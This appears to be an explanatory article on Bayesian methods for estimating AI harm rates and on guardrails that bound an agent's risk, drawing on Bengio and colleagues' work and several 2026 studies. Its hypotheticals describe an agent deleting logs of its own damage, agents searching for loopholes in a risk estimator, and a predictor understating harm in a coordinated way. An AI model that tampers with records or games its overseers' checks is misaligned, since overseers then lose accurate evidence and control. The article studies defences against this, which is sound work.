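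The testers compute the tail measure, like the average, separately for each posterior sample. They rank the prompts by harm probability, average the worst 5%, and report the spread across samples. In the cipher example, the tail measure is 2% in half the samples and 98% in the other half. If the testers ranked the prompts by posterior mean instead, they would report 50% and hide this disagreement.

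Raw counts overstate the harm rates of the worst-scoring prompts. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 3% probability of harm and testers run each one ten times, the 50 worst-scoring prompts will show an average harm rate of about 17% by chance alone. A model that shares information between prompts reduces this effect because it attributes part of the variation to chance.

### When a simpler model is enough

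The simplest Bayesian alternative gives each prompt its own harm probability with a Beta prior. Kher and colleagues use this model, and if k of n runs are harmful, the posterior is

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + k,\; \beta + n - k)$$

The posterior has an exact formula and needs no training. From its samples, testers can calculate the average harm rate, the number of prompts whose harm rate exceeds a limit, or the highest harm rate of any prompt. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues estimated a 0.9 probability that there is at least one harmful request that GPT-4o-mini refuses less than 2% of the time. Running each prompt once could reveal such a failure, but not how often it recurs.

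The prior strongly affects the estimated harm rate when there are many prompts and few runs of each. Suppose 1,000 prompts each give ten outputs, all harmless. With a separate uniform prior (α = β = 1) for each prompt, the estimated harm probability is 8.3% for every prompt and for the whole set, even though none of the 10,000 outputs was harmful. The worst prompt in a typical posterior draw would have a harm probability of about 48%.

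A *hierarchical* model avoids this by learning the prior from all the prompts. The budget example corresponds to a Beta prior with α = 0.125 and β = 1.125, under which ten harmless runs lower a prompt's estimate to 1.1%. After 10,000 harmless outputs, the learned prior would move much closer to zero.

Hierarchical regression goes further and lets prompts share information through recorded categories:

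$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_{\text{topic}} + v_{\text{attack}} + w_{\text{prompt}}$$

The model learns a separate variance for each group of effects. If role-play attacks often succeed, a new role-play prompt starts with a higher estimate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind for evaluations with nested structure. Its software works with logs from the Inspect evaluation tool. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which includes results on SafetyBench, used a non-Bayesian version with a separate term for each prompt to handle repeated runs. If prompts have no recorded categories, testers can group them by the similarity of their numerical features, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes.

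| Model | How prompts share information | Predictions for prompts nobody has run |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Beta model | Not at all | The prior only |
| Hierarchical regression | Recorded categories | The average for the prompt's categories |
| BayesAME | Scores of earlier models | Yes, if earlier models have run them |
| Bayesian neural network | Text of the prompt, and any settings | Yes |

A neural network can save only a limited share of the labels needed to estimate the overall harm rate. In the budget example, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a variance of 0.09 per label. A perfect harm model would explain all the variation between prompts and leave a variance of 0.05, so the corrected estimate would need 44% fewer labels for the same precision. A model that explained half of that variation would save 22%. Training the network also uses labels from the same budget, and might use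 more than the network saves.

A Bayesian neural network is worth using when testers need estimates for many prompts or settings that they cannot run, and when the text of a prompt predicts harm better than its recorded categories do. For example, 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures, ten values of top-p and five repetition penalties make 500,000 combinations. Separate Beta models would need runs for every combination, while a network can learn from a few thousand of them that risk rises with temperature for some kinds of request and not for others. Hierarchical regression can also learn such patterns if the testers know which interactions to include. They should fit it first, and switch to a network only if it predicts held-out labels better.

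## Deciding whether a predicted risk is acceptable

An overall harm rate doesn't settle whether one particular output or action should go ahead. Suppose an AI agent asks to run a command on a company's server, and three hypotheses about the result remain possible. They have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and give harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60. The company accepts a risk of up to 8%. Four common rules lead to three different decisions:

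| Rule | Value for this command | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the average with the limit | 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.062 | Permit |
| Compare an upper quantile with the limit | 95th percentile: 0.10 | Block |
| Compare the worst plausible hypothesis with the limit | Highest harm probability among hypotheses with a weight of at least 0.05: 0.60 | Block |
| Refer cases with high epistemic uncertainty | Standard deviation of the harm probability: 0.13, above a cut-off of 0.05 | Ask a person |

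With a Bayesian neural network, K posterior samples take the place of the hypotheses, and each has a weight of 1/K.

### When the average is enough

Suppose a harmful event costs the company 1,000 units and blocking the command costs 80 in lost work. The expected cost of permitting the command is 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.05 × 600 = 62, which is 1,000 times the average harm probability of 6.2%. Since 62 is less than 80, the company should permit the command. In general, it should permit an action when the average harm probability is below the cost of blocking divided by the cost of harm, which is 8% here.

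If every hypothesis gives a second command a risk of 0.062, that command has the same expected loss as the first. If the company trusts the posterior, disagreement between hypotheses shouldn't affect a one-off choice, just as it shouldn't affect a bet on the next output. Any extra caution because of that disagreement needs a separate argument.

One such argument is that many harm events together may cost more than the sum of their separate costs. If the company permits 1,000 runs, the second command will do harm about 62 times. The first will do harm about 10, 100 or 600 times, depending on which hypothesis is right. Suppose more than 500 harm events would also close the business, at a cost of a million units. This raises the expected cost of the first command by 50,000, from 62,000 to 112,000. Blocking all the runs costs 80,000, so the company should now block the first command and still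 permit the second.

This argument for caution is weaker if the company can see each harm event and stop. In the 0.60 case, a company that stops if two or more of the first ten runs cause harm will do so 99.8% of the time, after about six harm events instead of 600. The argument is strongest when harm is irreversible or goes unnoticed.

Another argument applies when a law or contract limits the harm probability itself. The first command has a 30% chance of breaching an 8% limit, which is the combined probability of the two hypotheses that put its harm probability above 8%. Using the 95th percentile amounts to assuming that a breach of any size is 20 times as bad as blocking the command. For example, the 95th percentile would still be 0.10 if the least likely hypothesis gave a harm probability of 1 instead of 0.60.

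### When to ask a person

Suppose a specialist can find out which hypothesis is right for 5 units. The company would then permit the command in the 0.01 case, at an expected cost of 10, and block it in the other two, at a cost of 80. The average is 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 80 = 31, or 36 with the specialist's fee, compared with 62 for permitting the command without review. If c_H is the cost of harm and c_B the cost of blocking, the expected saving before the fee is

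$$\min(\bar p\,c_H,\; c_B) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(p_k\,c_H,\; c_B)$$

The saving is 62 − 31 = 31 for this command and zero for the command on which all the hypotheses agree. It is also zero for a command whose posterior samples are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, because blocking is the better choice under every sample. That command has a standard deviation of 0.17, so a cut-off on epistemic uncertainty would send it to the specialist for no benefit. The company should refer a case only if the expected saving is greater than the specialist's fee.

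A specialist who can inspect a finished output before its release may also resolve aleatoric uncertainty. If the inspection shows whether the output is harmful, the expected cost at a known risk of 6.2% is 5 + 0.062 × 80, or about 10, even though there is no epistemic uncertainty. No version of this rule helps when all the posterior samples wrongly indicate that an action is safe, because the specialist never sees the case.

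### Bounding the true harm probability

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed the theory behind the rule of the worst plausible hypothesis in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They want a guardrail that checks every action an AI agent proposes and rejects those that may be too risky. The true probability of harm is unknown, so they look for an upper bound on it that a computer could in principle calculate from the data.

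A *hypothesis* in their framework is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise. Harm is a yes-or-no variable, H, and each hypothesis i gives a probability, pᵢ, that harm occurs in a particular context, which includes the proposed action. The framework does not require a written definition of harm, but it needs a source of data that carries information about harm. The team leaves the design of that source to future work.

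The paper illustrates the problem with a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. If the correct expert is in the minority, the committee's average can understate the risk. The highest estimate can't understate it, because it is at least as high as the correct expert's, but it may come from someone whose theory the data have nearly ruled out. The two main results therefore use the posterior weights to limit which estimates count.

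#### Independent data

The bound for independent data rests on these assumptions:

- The hypotheses form a *countable* list, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- No two of them describe the same distribution of data.
- The true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior probability above zero.
- The observations are independent draws from the distribution that the true hypothesis describes.

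The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its harm probability and picks the hypothesis j with the largest product. Once there is enough data, the true harm probability is no higher than p_j. The proof uses an older theorem by Doob, which implies that the true hypothesis eventually has the largest posterior weight. Writing * for the true hypothesis, we then have

$$P(*\mid D)\,p_j \;\ge\; P(j\mid D)\,p_j \;\ge\; P(*\mid D)\,p_*$$

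The left inequality holds because the true hypothesis has the most weight, and the right one holds because j has the largest product. Dividing by P(\* | D) gives p_j ≥ p_\*.

For the command on the server, the products are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.030. The least likely hypothesis has the largest product, so the bound is 0.60, almost ten times the average. Small changes in the weights can change the bound a lot. With weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, the products are 0.0071, 0.025 and 0.024, and the bound falls to 0.10. If the 0.60 hypothesis were true, this bound would be far too low. The bound can fail in this way when the true hypothesis doesn't yet have the most weight.

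The proposition does not specify how much data is needed, and testers can't check directly whether they have enough. Bengio and colleagues do show that, on average, each observation raises the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight relative to a rival's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. If the observations are runs of the same command and its true risk is 0.10, each run adds an average of about 0.14 nats of evidence against the 0.01 hypothesis. If that rival leads by a weight of 0.70 to 0.25, about seven runs would cancel its lead on average.

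#### Dependent data

An agent's data are rarely independent, because each result influences what the agent tries next. The bound for dependent data therefore drops the independence assumption, and it also allows duplicate hypotheses. It still requires the true hypothesis to be on a countable list and to have positive prior probability.

The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which cannot rise on average when the data come from that hypothesis. Suppose the true risk is 0.5, a rival hypothesis puts it at 1, and each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. The inverse weight starts at 2. It rises to 3 after a harmful run and falls to 1 after a harmless one, so its average is still 2. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. With a prior of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the weight stays at or above 0.01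 forever with at least 95% probability.

The guardrail can therefore ignore hypotheses with very low weights. It sorts them from most to least likely and includes the nth in its *plausible set* if

$$P(i_n\mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} P(i_m\mid D)$$

A hypothesis is in the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains the true hypothesis. In that case, the highest harm probability given by any hypothesis in the set is at least as large as the true harm probability, at every time and in every context.

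With α = 0.1, the plausible set for the server command contains the first two hypotheses, because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95 but 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The bound is therefore 0.10. With α = 0.05, the hypothesis that predicts a 0.60 probability of harm just qualifies, and the bound rises to 0.60. With α = 0.3, only the most likely hypothesis remains, and the bound falls to 0.01, well below the average of 0.062. Using the worst plausible hypothesis can therefore be less cautious than using the average.

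The probability that the bound holds depends on the prior. If the three hypotheses began with equal priors, α = 0.1 requires δ to be above 0.3, so the bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of just under 70%. Raising that probability to 95% requires α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Only the most cautious value, 0.60, then has that guarantee.

### An experiment with an exploding slot machine

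Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see ten features of each arm, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that are 1. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, updates them after each reward, and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

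If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, like a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes with each of these guardrails, at several risk limits:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
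|---|---|---|
| True harm probability, which a real guardrail would not know | Near zero at low limits, frequent at a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Bound for independent data | Few | Low |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 0 | Few, because it rejects almost every arm | Low |
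| Bound for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | Higher up to a point, then limited by early explosions |

With intermediate values of α, the bound for dependent data performed much like the average. It sometimes had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer this bound to the average with a well-chosen limit. The bound for independent data was about as cautious as the bound for dependent data with a low α. The independent-data bound also assumes distinct hypotheses, and neither this assumption nor independence held in the experiment.

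Even the guardrail that used the true harm probability allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each step separately. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a total risk of 93%. Keeping the total below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

The team also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which drops to zero, and so guarantees nothing, when α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above this minimum. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous arms, where underestimating the risk matters less.

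The simulation did not involve a neural network. In his blog post about the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls the simulations toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. A computer can update 1,024 weights by Bayes' rule without approximation, and the correct list was always among the candidates.

### From a list of hypotheses to network weights

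Neither bound applies directly to a Bayesian neural network, because its weights are continuous and a Gaussian prior gives every exact setting of them a probability of zero. The bound for dependent data would then need an α below zero.

Computers round weights, so the number of settings is finite, but 700 weights with 16 bits each still have 2¹¹²⁰⁰ possible settings. If all were equally likely in advance, the true setting would have a prior below 10⁻³³⁷¹, and α would have to be even smaller. With δ = 0.05, the plausible set would include every setting that fits the labels at least one twentieth as well as the average over the prior. Many of these settings would fit poorly and could predict almost anything for an unfamiliar prompt, so the bound would often be close to 1.

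The bound for independent data doesn't use α, but extending it to continuous weights makes the result depend on the scale on which the parameters are measured. The natural extension would maximise the posterior density times the harm probability. In the one-parameter harm model with 3 harmful outputs in 20 and a flat prior on the log-odds, the maximum is at 15.8% if the density is measured over probabilities and at 19.0% if over log-odds. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence theorems exist for smooth families with continuous parameters, but these require conditions that deep networks violate, since many settings of their weights give identical predictions.

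#### Approximate posteriors

Testers who have only posterior samples could use the highest harm probability among them. For the server command, ten independent samples would miss the 0.60 hypothesis about 60% of the time, and testers would need 59 to include it with 95% probability. The maximum tends to rise as testers draw more samples, so the rule becomes stricter without any new evidence. A quantile is more practical because it converges to a fixed value, but it has no such guarantee.

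These figures are based on draws from the exact posterior, which an ensemble does not provide. Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior, because the guardrail has to search for cautious hypotheses while the agent waits. They suggest training a network to propose such hypotheses quickly.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of a *safe set*, the states in which a system causes no harm. Enforcing an inner approximation, which lies within the true safe set, preserves safety but may forbid harmless behaviour. An outer approximation extends beyond the true safe set, so enforcing it may permit harm. Robotics has methods for reasoning about such errors, but researchers have not yet applied them systematically to large AI models. Testers cannot tell from a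 harm model's posterior samples which kind of approximation they have.

#### A missing true hypothesis

Both bounds can fail if the true hypothesis is not on the list, a form of the misspecification that affects all Bayesian models. Bengio and colleagues give an example with coins that can be adapted to harm. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.5, but the only hypotheses are 0.1 and 0.9. Each harmless run multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by nine, and each harmful run divides them by nine. A surplus of ten harmless results, which is typical after 100 runs, makes the odds about 3.5 billion to one in favour of 0.1. Both guardrails would then give a bound of 0.1, one fifth of the true risk. A later surplus of harmful results would favour 0.9 just as strongly, and the posterior would keep switching between the two forever.

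#### Too much caution

A guardrail can also be safe but useless. For example, one hypothesis might be that every action the agent has tried is harmless and every untried action is certain to do harm. This hypothesis is consistent with all past results. If it stays in the plausible set, the guardrail blocks every new action, and the agent never collects the data that would refute it.

Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If the mentor takes an action that a hypothesis predicts will be harmful and no harm follows, that hypothesis loses its weight. This helps only with actions the mentor is willing to demonstrate.

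### An agent that looks for errors

When the exact bound for dependent data holds, it holds in all contexts at once, so unlike a calibrated average, it prevents an agent from finding an exception by choosing its action carefully.

An approximate bound does not provide this protection. Suppose every available action has a true harm probability of 20%, and the guardrail's estimate of the log-odds has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. About 6% of the actions will appear to be below a 5% limit. If the agent keeps proposing different actions until one passes, it will succeed within 40 attempts about 91% of the time, and the permitted action will still have a 20% probability of harm.

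This can happen even if the agent intends no harm, as long as it has many chances and a reason to keep trying. Training an agent to get its actions approved would make the search more efficient. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator", but do not offer a solution. Testers can at least limit the number of attempts and measure harm rates separately for actions that pass immediately and those that pass after repeated rejections.

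### Harm and recorded harm

A guardrail learns from records of harm, and those records may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses. Under the first, H = 1 means that harm occurred, and under the second, it means that someone or something recorded harm. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so correct records never change the hypotheses' relative weights.

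Suppose the actual-harm hypothesis has a weight of 0.1 and the recorded-harm hypothesis 0.9. The agent proposes to delete a log that would show damage it has done. The harm probability is 0.9 under the actual-harm hypothesis and 0 under the recorded-harm hypothesis, because there will be nothing left to record. The weighted average is 0.09, so a guardrail that uses the average with a limit of 0.1 would permit the deletion. The bound for dependent data with α = 0.05 includes both hypotheses and gives 0.9, so a guardrail using the bound with the same limit would block the deletion.

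If the agent deletes the log, the missing record counts as evidence for the wrong hypothesis. The actual-harm hypothesis had given only a 10% probability to a record of no harm, so its weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.011. The hypothesis is then no longer in the plausible set, so the guardrail will permit the next deletion, and more data would make this problem worse.

Bengio and colleagues therefore aim to prevent the first act of tampering. The plausible set contains both hypotheses the whole time the recording works, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches zero. A guardrail can then avoid the first failure if the actual-harm hypothesis counts tampering as harmful. A smaller α also makes the guardrail more cautious about everything else.

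An ordinary harm model predicts a judge's labels. All its posterior samples are predictions of recorded harm, so the spread among them doesn't reflect the possibility that a label differs from the actual outcome. To represent that possibility, testers would have to treat actual harm as an unobserved variable and the judge's label as imperfect evidence about it. They would also need evidence from outside the recording system, such as an independent copy of the logs.

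### Attempts to close the gaps

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, propose a design that addresses some of these problems. The system would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language. It would store most of its sources as claims, such as "the judge called this output harmful", and treat the truth of each claim as a separate unknown. Separating a claim from its truth is close to distinguishing recorded harm from actual harm. The paper sets requirements for converting data into this form but doesn't provide an algorithm.

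The team still assumes that at least one of the world models the system considers is correct. They defend this assumption by allowing models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code. A harm model with a fixed design and a fixed list of inputs has no comparable defence.

The guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 50% to 59% adds only 0.36, so the rule is sensitive to rare harms. The guardrail uses the system's estimate of the posterior average instead of searching for the worst plausible hypothesis, and its threshold is low enough to allow for errors in that estimate. It also treats withholding as the safe option, which may be wrong if someone urgently needs medical advice.

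Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define a standard for approximation errors, called *epistemic caution*. A system violates this standard when it is very confident but the exact posterior does not support that confidence, for example when the system gives a harm probability below 1% and the posterior gives more than 2%. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, assuming the system's estimates converge to the posterior on the questions it will meet. After any finite amount of training, some overconfident answers may remain, and the paper does not cover adversarial queries designed to find them.

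The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a system that understates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It bounds the probability of this by the share of such systems among untrained systems with a similar training loss, multiplied by how much training could increase that share. The team argues that this product should be small, but neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are the main concern for a harm model trained on a few hundred labels.

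The theorem also does not cover how small risks accumulate. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and these effects added up, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 13%. The team suggests dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leaves the method to future work.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some practical evidence on whether blocking predicted harm makes agents safer. Language models predicted the consequences of an agent's actions. In one setting the agent could consult these predictions, and in another a guardrail blocked actions predicted to have bad consequences and prompted the agent to revise them. The predictors were not Bayesian, so the study tests the use of predicted risk but not the bounds.

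In simulated office tasks, blocking improved the safety scores of all four models tested by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it lowered task completion for three of them by up to 8 points. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for one model but lowered it for the other three. The models also processed about six times as much text with blocking in the office tasks and about three times as much in the household tasks.

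Zhao and colleagues also found that predictors could have high overall accuracy while missing many risky actions, because most actions were harmless. When they deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider its action, which would not require an accurate estimate of harm.
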